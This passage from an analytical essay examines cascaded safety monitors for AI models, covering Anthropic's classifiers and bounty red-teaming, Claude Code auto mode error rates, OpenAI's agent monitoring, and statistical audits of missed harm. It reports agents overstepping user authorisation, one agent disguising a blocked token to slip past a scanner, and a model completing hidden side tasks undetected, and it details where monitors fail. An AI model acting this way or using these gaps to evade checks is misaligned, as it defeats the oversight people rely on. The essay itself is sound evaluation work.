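Discovery times also don't establish that the final system is harder to beat. Its single vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that the first high-risk vulnerability in every other system was found sooner. But the fastest of 13 discoveries in one system will usually be quicker than a lone discovery in another, even if the two systems are equally hard to beat.

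### Changes between the rounds

Before testing the two-stage system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones with their grading checklists. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and shifted money towards attacks that answered more questions in more detail. These changes should have made serious attacks easier to find or more worthwhile, so the later systems may be better than they appear from their counts.

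Another change may have had the opposite effect. Queries no longer used up participants' credits, which could have encouraged more low-effort attempts and so lowered the number of discoveries per query. The number of queries also depends on the classifiers, because it counts only those from participants who had more than 5 percent of their queries refused.

The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 for the two middle systems and then to Sonnet 4.5 for the final one. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the first change mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The final system's results depend more on the guarded model, because its probe reads that model's activations.

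The results depend at least as much on who the attackers are. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert red-teamers outside it did, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme measures how hard a system is to break for the people who take part, and a well-funded attacker may be more like the experts.

### Why averaging helped

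Cunningham and colleagues based the final system's design on the errors their monitors made on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work was never used for training. They set each monitor to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations. The probe let about 1.4 percent of attacks succeed, fewer than the smaller language-model classifier and slightly more than the Haiku 4.5 classifier.

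The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's scores than the two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's worked better than averaging the two language models' scores, even though running two language models costs more. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

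A veto cascade uses the probe's score to decide whether to escalate and then discards it. Suppose the probe gives an attack a 95 percent chance of being harmful and stage 2 gives it 30 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, a veto cascade would clear the attack, since only stage 2's score counts. The averaging rule would flag it. In log-odds the scores are 2.94 and −0.85, and their weighted sum is 0.55 × 2.94 − 0.45 × 0.85 = 1.24, equivalent to a 78 percent chance of harm.

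Averaging can add false alarms in the same way, so a fair comparison has to hold the false alarm rate constant. In the earlier bell-curve example, harmful cases score three standard deviations higher than harmless ones. We assume here that stage 2 is as accurate as stage 1. Stage 1 escalates 5.5 percent of cases, and the final threshold allows 0.1 percent false alarms.

| Rule | Detection rate if errors are independent | Detection rate if scores are identical |
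|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 alone | 46% | 46% |
| Veto | 75% | 46% |
| Averaging | 85% | 46% |

Both rules gain from independent errors, because harmless cases that look bad to one monitor usually look fine to the other. Averaging gains more because it accounts for how far each score is above or below its threshold. Real monitors fall between the two columns. Neither rule can catch more than 92 percent of harmful cases here, because stage 1 never escalates the other 8 percent.

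The cascade therefore depends heavily on the probe being hard to fool. Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's output. However, in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on a small open model against an automated attacker that knew which safeguard it faced. A probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary prompts blocked none of the attacks aimed at it. This probe was simpler than Anthropic's, and the attacker could check each attempt against it directly, which bounty participants could not do.

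Alotaibi and Ahmed also looked at which harmful requests got through each safeguard. As a baseline, they ran the same attack twice against the model with no safeguards, and the two runs succeeded on many of the same requests. The overlap between safeguards did not differ measurably from that baseline for any of the 21 pairs, so the experiment gave no evidence that different kinds of safeguard fail on different requests. In a further test, multiplying the safeguards' separate miss rates made the full set look stronger than it was. Anthropic avoids that mistake by attacking the assembled cascade.

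The correlation between scores also doesn't show how many attacks both stages would miss. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the attacks that the probe failed to escalate would have been caught by the classifier, so readers can't calculate the cascade's retention from their data. Anthropic has since published such a figure for another monitor. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude gives a short safety assessment after each of its responses. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, these assessments flag 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. As stage 1 of a veto cascade with that classifier, they would have a retention of 78 percent.

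### From conversations to agent actions

The cost calculation and the design both carry over directly to agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar cascade to guard against misuse of the model for hacking. A probe escalates whatever looks related to cybersecurity, and the cascade then combines the probe's score with a language model's to determine whether to block it. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agentic tasks. Because recognising a topic is easier than recognising harm, this probe may escalate nearly all the harmful cases, but it must also escalate a good deal of ordinary security work. Anthropic doesn't give the escalation rate.

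Escalated cases are harder to judge for cyber requests than for weapons. Anthropic explains in its account of the cyber safeguards that breaking into a system can be a crime or a legitimate security test, depending on who does it and with what authorisation. The record may not include that information, and a more capable stage 2 can't supply it. Anthropic therefore uses a "safety margin", which means it blocks some requests that are probably harmless.

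At the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its classifiers for hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. This upper limit isn't comparable with the 0.05 percent above, because a session can contain many queries and the classifiers cover far more subjects. Anthropic limits the effect of false alarms by passing blocked requests to a less capable model. It later retrained the biology classifier to trigger on far fewer harmless requests.

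Red-teaming on agentic tasks has given results similar to those of the weapons programme, with similar limits. A bounty programme of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. For Fable 5.1, the testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from the model alone. In four sessions, it obtained one with the help of a second, weaker model. Most of what Fable 5.1 contributed was material that Anthropic's policy allows, so even a flawless classifier that judged each request separately would have let it through.

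The weapons results are less informative about accidents and sabotage. A strategy that got past the cascade on five of the eight questions didn't count as a high-risk vulnerability, but one success can be enough to cause serious harm when an agent has access to a live database. The cascade also has to judge a destructive command before the command runs, whereas it can stop a reply halfway through, when the user has only part of the answer.

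The attackers in the programme were also people trying to persuade a model to help them. No bounty participant tested the case where an agent itself works against its developer, in which the probe would be reading the attacker's own activations. In a separate evaluation of hidden side tasks, which used a language model as the monitor instead of this cascade, Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards) succeeded without detection in up to 22 percent of attempts.

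Finally, a cascade can catch attacks only while it is running. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors, a much larger gap. Those exchanges don't appear in any of the error rates or red-team counts.

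## Error rates from deployed agent monitors

The red-teaming results concern conversations about weapons. The most detailed error rates for a cascade that judges an agent's actions come from Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier replaces the user's approval of each command. Anthropic reports these rates separately for stage 1 and for the whole cascade, so readers can work out which stage lets harmful actions through.

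### The order of checks

In the version that Anthropic tested, an action could go through up to four checks before it ran.

| Check | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and commands the user has approved in advance | Allowed |
| Project edits | Changes to files inside the project's folder | Allowed |
| Stage 1 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project | Allowed or escalated |
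| Stage 2 | Actions that stage 1 flags | Allowed or blocked |

Stage 1 is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Stage 2 uses the same model and the same input, except that the final instruction is to reason carefully before deciding. Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so this is a veto cascade.

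Most actions are exempt and never reach the classifier. The exemptions work like an extra first stage that takes almost no compute, and like any first stage, they can let harmful actions through. Anthropic exempts project edits because users can review them through version control. If an agent writes a harmful script inside the project, the classifier judges the script's contents when the agent tries to run it.

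Commands that the user has approved in advance are a bigger risk. Auto mode suspends broad permissions, such as one to run any Python script, because otherwise the classifier would never see the commands that can do the most damage. Narrow permissions stay in force, and Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that these can still let a destructive argument through. It offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, but users who turn it on wait longer. This is the same tradeoff as lowering stage 1's threshold, but with a list of rules in place of a score.

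### Where the misses happen

Anthropic used three test sets. One contains 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised and either an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Another contains synthetic data leaks, many of them disguised.

| Test set | Measure | After stage 1 | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
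| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage 2 cancels 95 percent of stage 1's false alarms, but it also cancels some correct alarms. Of every 100 overeager actions, stage 1 escalates 93.4 and the cascade blocks 83. Stage 2 therefore clears 10.4 of the 93.4, or about 11 percent. It clears about 4 percent of the synthetic leaks that stage 1 escalates.

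In the running example of a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, these rates would give the following results if every action reached the classifier:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 clears | 7 | 914,900 |
| Stage 2 clears | 10 | 81,000 |
| Auto mode blocks | 83 | 4,000 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only about 1 in 900 of the actions that stage 1 flags would be harmful, compared with 1 in 49 of those that both stages flag. Stage 2 accounts for about 61 percent of the missed overeager actions and 68 percent of the missed leaks. Even with a perfect stage 1, the miss rate on overeager actions would be at least 10.4 percent.

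Anthropic doesn't say how many dangerous actions stage 2 would catch if it ran on everything, but the figures put limits on it. For overeager actions, stage 2 would catch at least the 83 percent it already catches, and at most about 90 percent, if it also caught all of the 6.6 percent that stage 1 clears. By the earlier bounds on joint detection, auto mode's retention is therefore between 93 and 100 percent for overeager actions, and between 98 and 100 percent for the synthetic leaks.

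The true retention depends on whether written reasoning would catch what the one-token answer misses. Two runs of the same model on the same input probably miss many of the same things, which would put retention near the top of the range. But a command that a script assembles in several steps may be hard to recognise without reasoning through those steps, which would lower retention.

So auto mode detects only slightly less than running stage 2 on every action would. It detects about a ninth fewer overeager actions than stage 1 alone, but it blocks 0.4 percent of ordinary actions instead of 8.5 percent.

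These estimates are rough, because the 17 percent miss rate represents only nine of 52 actions. Its 95 percent interval is roughly 9 to 30 percent. Stage 1's 6.6 percent corresponds to 3.4 actions, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs, and the interval for that rate is about 2 to 17 percent. On the real cases, the finding that stage 2 causes most of the misses is based on only five or six actions. The synthetic leaks support it better, since stage 2 caused 39 of the 57 misses.

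The 52 overeager actions in the test set are also all ones that somebody noticed, and the classifier may well miss a larger share of those that escape everyone's attention.

### Danger and permission

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly labelled the action as dangerous but wrongly labelled it as authorised by the user. For example, a user asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and Claude force-pushes without being asked to, overwriting the history of a shared branch.

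This may explain why stage 2 detects less despite reasoning more. Written reasoning lets it look for evidence that an action is allowed. It cancels many false alarms this way, but it sometimes accepts insufficient evidence. More computation would help only if it made the model better at judging permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

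The classifier performed worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's own prose and tool outputs. A version that read only the tool calls had the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Letting users authorise risky actions therefore means accepting some misses.

Anthropic has since limited what users can authorize. According to its configuration guide, the classifier now blocks data leaks whatever the user has said. Users can authorize most other destructive actions only by describing the exact action. Asking Claude to "force-push this branch" is specific enough, but asking it to "clean up the repo" is not. These rules target the errors Anthropic found and should reduce misses more at stage 2 than at stage 1.

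### What the second stage saves

With an activation probe as stage 1, an escalation rate of 8.5 percent would cut computation nearly 12-fold. Auto mode saves much less because its two stages use the same model and read the same record. Stage 2's input takes little computation, since the provider has just processed nearly all of it for stage 1 and can reuse the stored result. The cascade saves computation mainly by skipping the written reasoning when stage 1 does not escalate.

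To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the record is 20,000 tokens long and the provider has 19,000 of them stored from the previous check. Suppose also that stage 2 writes 500 tokens, and that, compared with reading a new token, reading a stored one costs a tenth as much and writing one costs five times as much.

| | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 2,900 | 5 | 2,905 |
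| Stage 2, after stage 1 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 4,500 |
| Stage 2 alone, on every action | 2,900 | 2,500 | 5,400 |

The cascade uses 2,905 + 0.085 × 4,500, or about 3,290 units per action. Running stage 2 on everything would use 1.6 times as much. Even if stage 1 never escalated anything, that ratio would rise to only 1.9.

The saving in time is larger. If stage 1 takes 0.5 seconds and stage 2 takes 5 seconds, the average wait falls from 5 seconds to about 0.9 seconds. Each command has to wait for the verdict, so users may care more about the time saved than about the computation saved.

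Exempt actions add to both savings because no model checks them. If all 10,000 test calls were of the kind that reach the classifier, stage 2 would run on less than about 4 percent of the agent's actions.

### What happens after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user has to approve actions again. A false alarm therefore usually leads only to a retry, as long as stage 2 keeps false alarms rare. An agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions on average with stage 1 alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

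Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. Suppose an agent tries three versions of a dangerous command, and the classifier has a 17 percent chance of missing each one. If these errors were independent, at least one version would get through 43 percent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier should classify similar commands similarly, and because Anthropic tells Claude not to work around a block.

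Unattended runs are more exposed. In the version Anthropic first described, repeated blocks ended such a run. According to *Permission modes*, a page in Anthropic's current documentation, Claude now keeps working after repeated blocks, though the blocked action still doesn't run. An agent that keeps looking for a way around the blocks would therefore get more than three attempts.

### Compared with human approval

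Human performance on the same job provides a baseline for judging auto mode's error rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

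Anthropic also reports how often only one of them stopped the command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

This joint count, which the experiments on prompts lacked, shows that people and the classifier tend to miss the same commands. The testers refused 14.6 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2 percent of those it allowed. If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, instead of 6. This fits the earlier prediction that a second monitor does worse on harm that the first one misses. Having the testers check everything that auto mode allowed would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0 to 89.6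 percent.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. People might therefore do better if they saw only the few actions that a monitor flags. Even the early rate is low, though, so fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses.

The experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own work. The testers had no files to lose, and an odd command in an artificial environment may not have looked alarming. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the testers, and one who refused every command would have scored 100 percent. Claude Code's users refuse 3 percent of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, they were about 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. In the earlier test on overeager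 actions, auto mode was about 200 times as likely to block an overeager action as a harmless one.

The gap is so large that these doubts are unlikely to reverse it for typical users. Many of them weren't reviewing commands, since a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. The experiment provides little evidence about users who read every command carefully, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

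Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

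This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who use auto mode may do different work. The way sessions were selected could also distort it. If the safety systems flag sessions because Claude *attempted* something dangerous, the flagged sessions will include many in which auto mode blocked the attempt and no harm followed. Those sessions would lower auto mode's percentage, even though auto mode is meant to block such attempts. A fairer measure would be serious incidents per thousand sessions in each mode, flagged or not.

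It isn't clear whether the classifier in these later tests still had two stages. The August announcement mentions only "a classifier". The current documentation lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default model and describes a newer version in which Anthropic's servers check actions as part of the agent's own requests, but it doesn't give the number of stages in either version. The 89 percent figure therefore can't be split between stages, and it may describe a different system from the 83 percent figure.

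### Tests with planted attacks

Anthropic hired the AI safety company Apollo Research to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier against them, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

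Among the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Over all the attacks, shared and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. If the rates for unseen attacks had applied to all the attacks, it would have fallen to about 7.8 percent (0.5 × 12 + 0.02 × 88), so the improvement doesn't seem to come mainly from memorizing the shared attacks.

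The result also suggests that some of auto mode's misses came from missing information rather than poor judgement. For example, `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes, so it is harmless if there are none. A monitor can't tell from the command whether there are any, however well it reasons, but a quick check of the repository would show it. In such cases, giving both stages this information may help more than using a better model for stage 2.

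Anthropic doesn't report how the false alarm rate changed. A classifier that simply blocked more would also miss fewer attacks, so part of the improvement could come from a stricter threshold. Anthropic warns that the 7 percent applies only to these attacks, which are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 scenarios in which a web page or other tool output contained hostile instructions. It ran each one ten times.

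| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the approval monitor | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The perfect score is weak evidence of auto mode's effectiveness, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, 0.09 percent is two successful attacks. Codex's figures are better evidence of what a monitor can contribute. Its automatic reviewer seems to have stopped about 69 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results.

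### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI uses a different kind of first stage to guard against biological weapons. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that decides only whether a text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides which category of biological threat, if any, the text belongs to and whether the user may see it. The system checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to external tools and the final answer.

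A topic filter's escalation rate, and so the compute the monitor uses, depends mostly on what people use the product for. In auto mode, the rate depends on how cautious stage 1 is. If 2 percent of texts are about biology, a biology filter sends that 2 percent to the reasoning model. At a biotechnology company it might send nearly all of them, and a more accurate filter wouldn't reduce that share.

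In return, stage 1 has an easier task, as with Anthropic's cybersecurity probe. An attacker can still disguise a biological question as something else, but must also disguise the answer, which is hard to do while keeping it useful. Checking both the question and the answer gives the filter more than one chance to detect the attack.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the same design for cybersecurity, where ordinary programming work probably triggers the filter far more often. OpenAI reports that its final configuration blocked all the serious biological and cyber jailbreaks that its own red-teaming campaigns verified. It doesn't give separate detection rates for the filter and the reasoning model, so readers can't calculate retention or tell which of the two causes more misses, although they can for auto mode.

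Each miss also matters less here than it does for a shell command. In OpenAI's threat model, someone who wants to build a weapon has to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. OpenAI also looks for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations and can ban the user. If the monitor caught 10 percent of harmful exchanges and its errors were independent, it would have a 99.5 percent chance of catching at least one of 50 harmful exchanges. The errors won't be independent, because a disguise that works once will often work again, but a long project gives the monitor more opportunities than a single deletion.

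### People as the expensive stage

OpenAI also monitors the agents that its own staff use. In March 2026, one of its most capable models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed 99.9 percent of the company's internal coding traffic, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI passed the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. Stage 1 of this cascade is itself a powerful language model, and it saves human reviewers' limited time.

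Unlike auto mode, this monitor reviews actions after the agent has taken them. It can reveal that an agent has been getting around restrictions for a week, but a deletion will already have happened by the time anyone reads about it. Such a monitor's detection rate therefore includes harm that was noticed but not prevented.

The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. In a test on agent runs that OpenAI partly regenerated from real internal traffic, it gave a rating of 3 to about 0.01 percent of them and never gave a 4. At that rate, people would review about one run in 10,000. The GPT-5.5 card also reports how often the monitor gives serious cases a high enough rating:

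| Test cases | Rated 3 or higher | Rated 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 21 real transcripts that OpenAI labelled as severity 3 | 97.6% | Not given |
| 63 transcripts that it labelled as borderline | 69% | 98.2% |
| Severity 3 cases, after removing their category from the monitor's instructions | Under 50% | 95% |

OpenAI's monitor caught 100 percent of the sabotage attempts in one set and 99.1 percent in another. These rates are far higher than auto mode's 83 percent, but the two monitors have different tasks. OpenAI's monitor reads everything the agent saw, wrote and did, and it doesn't have to decide before the next command runs.

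The sample of real transcripts is also very small, at 21. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each, which measures its consistency on those transcripts but not how well it would do on others. Even if it had caught all 21 every time, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 84 percent.

Nearly all these rates come from the companies that built the monitors or from firms they hired. Outside tests have found gaps in both companies' systems. *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* (besthub.dev) summarises a stress test that included vaguely worded requests, where auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports several new vulnerabilities.

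In the last row of the table, OpenAI tries to estimate how the monitor would handle kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought of. When the instructions no longer described a category, the monitor still detected a problem 95 percent of the time, but it rated more than half of the cases below 3, the lowest rating that people review. Lowering the threshold to 2 would recover most of them, but would probably also give the reviewers far more to read, since nearly all the misbehaviour the monitor finds is minor.

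OpenAI responded by developing further stages that pick out unusual cases from those rated low. The investigative agent and automated investigation in its October 2026 system can examine cases that people would never have time to read, but a person will see one only if these stages also flag it as serious.

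## Measuring misses when the expensive stage rarely runs

Most of the error rates in the previous section come from actions that people had already identified as harmful or had invented for a test. In daily use, nobody has labeled the actions beforehand, and stage 2 examines only what stage 1 escalates, so the logs contain no stage 2 verdict on anything stage 1 cleared. If a developer counts only the harm that the cascade has confirmed, stage 1 will seem to have caught 100 percent of it, however much it misses.

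### Verification bias

Medicine has the same problem. Patients with an abnormal scan usually get a biopsy, which settles whether they have cancer, but patients with a normal scan usually don't get one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls the resulting error *partial verification bias*. It makes a test look better than it is at finding disease and worse than it is at recognising healthy people.

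Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients.

| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent. But only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans had a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 had cancer. The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, assumes that cancer is equally common among patients with the same scan result, whether or not they had a biopsy. Under that assumption, 50 of the 400 patients with normal scans had cancer. The same adjustment raises the number of cancers the scan detected from 50 to 67, so the corrected detection rate is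 67 out of 117, or 57 percent.

The correction works only if nothing besides the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors biopsied some patients with normal scans because of worrying symptoms, the correction would overestimate the number of missed cancers. It also needs biopsies from some patients with normal scans. An ordinary cascade provides no equivalent data, because stage 2 checks every escalated action and none of the cleared ones.

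A developer can still use the logs to measure directly what share of escalated actions are harmful. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive values are unbiased when referral depends only on the test result.

Checking some cleared cases still gives an unreliable correction if the checks find few misses. In the example, the corrected detection rate would have been 77 percent if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, 87 percent if they had found one, and 100 percent if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had the definitive test. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95 percent of corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of about 100 people who all had the definitive test would have been as precise.

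A monitor can have high overall accuracy and still miss much of the harm, so its detection rate has to be measured separately. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) shows that if a medical triage system is wrong about at most 10 percent of patients, and 22.8 percent of patients have the condition, it could still miss 44 percent of those who have it. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor can be right about 99.99 percent of actions and miss every harmful one.

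### Auditing cleared actions at random

Measuring what stage 1 misses requires examining some of the actions it clears, and the simplest method is to pick them at random. Suppose stage 1 catches 93.4 percent of harmful actions, as in auto mode, and escalates 5.5 percent of all actions, as in Anthropic's probe cascade. Of a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, it clears 945,000, including 6.6 harmful ones on average. Auditing 1 percent of the cleared actions would mean examining 9,450 a day and finding a miss about once every 15 days on average.

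On most days, then, the audit finds nothing. By the *rule of three*, if a random sample of n cases contains no harm, the true rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. (At a rate of 3/n, the chance of a clean sample would be about e⁻³, or 5 percent.) After one clean day the limit is 3/9,450, so there could still be up to 300 misses among the 945,000 cleared actions.

That is useless when only 100 harmful actions exist. Even if stage 1 had missed all 100, the audit would have had a 37 percent chance of finding none of them. A developer who knows that stage 1 caught 93 harmful actions, but not how many there were in total, could conclude only that it catches at least 24 percent of them.

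A year-long audit would give a more precise estimate. It would find about 24 misses, which would put the true number between 4.2 and 9.8 a day and stage 1's detection rate between about 90 and 96 percent. But by then the developer will probably have replaced the agent's model, perhaps more than once, so the estimate may not apply to the model in use.

It takes even longer to learn what kinds of harm stage 1 misses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) assumes that a search through sampled records will detect a new type of misbehaviour once it appears at least ten times. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least ten cases, a sample must be large enough to include about 16 on average. Even if all of stage 1's misses were of the same type, the 1 percent audit would need about eight months to collect that many.

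The audit should sample whole trajectories. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that a scanner had blocked from using an authentication token. The agent split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them when its program ran, so the complete token never reached the scanner. An auditor who sampled only one of those steps might see nothing wrong. However, several misses may come from the same trajectory, which makes the estimate less certain than it would be with the same number of independent misses.

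### Who checks the sample

These calculations assume an auditor who makes no mistakes. Only about 1 in 143,000 cleared actions is harmful. An auditor who wrongly labels one harmless action in 10,000 as harmful would report about 14 false misses for every real one, so the estimated number of misses would be far too high.

Human review is also expensive. At one minute per action, reviewing 9,450 actions a day takes nearly 160 hours, the work of about 20 full-time reviewers. A developer would more likely run stage 2 on the sample and have people check only the actions it flags. If stage 2 flags one harmless action in 1,000, people would have about nine false alarms to check a day.

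But an audit by stage 2 measures retention rather than detection, because it can't find harm that both stages miss. In the running example, stage 2 recognised only 4 of the 10 harmful actions that stage 1 had cleared. At that rate, the audit would find a miss every 38 days instead of every 15 days, as calculated above.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns about a related mistake, *differential verification*. If doctors use a better reference test for patients who test positive than for those who test negative, the test being evaluated looks more accurate than it is. A company makes the same mistake if people carefully review the escalated actions and a language model alone reviews the cleared ones.

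### Sampling near the threshold

Harmful actions that stage 1 misses often score just below its threshold, so an audit can find more of them by sampling more heavily there. Suppose 45,000 of the cleared actions score just under the threshold and include 4.6 of the 6.6 misses, while the other 900,000 include the remaining 2. With the same 9,450 checks, the developer could audit 5 percent of the first group and 0.8 percent of the second.

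The estimate then has to correct for the uneven sampling. *Inverse-probability weighting* counts each miss as one divided by its chance of selection. A miss in the band counts as 20, because the audit examines one action in 20 there, and a miss elsewhere counts as 125. On average this gives the right total:

0.05 × 4.6 × 20 + 0.008 × 2 × 125 = 6.6.

| | Uniform audit | Weighted audit |
|---|---|---|
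| Checks a day | 9,450 | 9,450 |
| Average time between finds | 15 days | 4 days |
| Variance of the daily estimate | 660 | 342 |

The weighted audit finds nearly four times as many misses but reduces the variance of the estimate by only about half, so it is as precise as a uniform audit with nearly twice as many checks. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 2 misses outside the band, which the audit rarely finds but weights heavily when it does. In a typical month there is a 62 percent chance that it finds neither, and the estimate for that month will then probably be too low.

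Weighting makes the estimate less precise when stage 1 gives its misses low scores. If only 0.6 of the 6.6 misses were in the band, the variance would be 762, higher than with uniform sampling. The attacks buried in long prompts might well follow this pattern, since they got the same probe scores as ordinary code. If the developer audits *only* the band, no weighting can reveal misses elsewhere, because they had no chance of selection. Cronin and Vickers similarly warn that, in studies of blood tests for prostate cancer, researchers shouldn't estimate a detection rate for test levels at which no man gets a biopsy.

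### Letting the audits set the threshold

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use weighted audits to adjust the threshold automatically. An AI system makes decisions and attaches a confidence score to each. An expert checks every decision whose confidence is below the threshold, and a random share γ of the others. They aim to keep the share of errors that escape the expert at a chosen level α. For an agent monitor, the expert is stage 2, and an error is a harmful action that stage 1 would clear.

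After each error that the expert finds, the threshold changes by

η × (1 − π − α) / π,

where π was the chance that the expert would check that decision, and η sets the size of the steps. Suppose γ is 1 percent and α is 5 percent. An error found below the threshold, where π is 1, lowers the threshold by 0.05η. An error found by a random check raises it by 94η, so that the expert sees many more decisions. The threshold is stable when about 1,880 ordinary finds accompany each random one. Since each random find stands for about 99 errors that nobody checked, 99 of every 1,980 errors escape, which is the intended 5 percent.

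The method needs no assumptions about the scores or about how the AI system changes over time. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the difference between the actual and intended shares is at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / number of errors so far.

When harm is rare, this guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With η at 0.001 and 100 harmful actions a day, it holds to within 11 percentage points after 100 days and to within 3 after a year. A larger η would tighten it, but at 0.01 a single harmful action found by a random check would move the threshold by 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, and stage 2 would then have to check nearly everything for days.

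Gibbs and colleagues offer a version for rare errors, which limits missed errors as a share of *all* decisions. The guarantee is stronger but covers a weaker property, since the company in the example could clear every action and still meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. Their safety tests used sets in which 21 and 30 percent of responses were unsafe. The share of errors that escaped was close to the target, though slightly above it on one set. They assume that the expert is always right and that every check costs the same.

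### What an audit costs

An audit by stage 2 costs as much as the random checks described earlier. The table shows the cost and the results when stage 1 is an activation probe.

| Share of cleared actions audited | Extra stage 2 runs a day | Saving | Days between finds | Limit on daily misses after one clean day |
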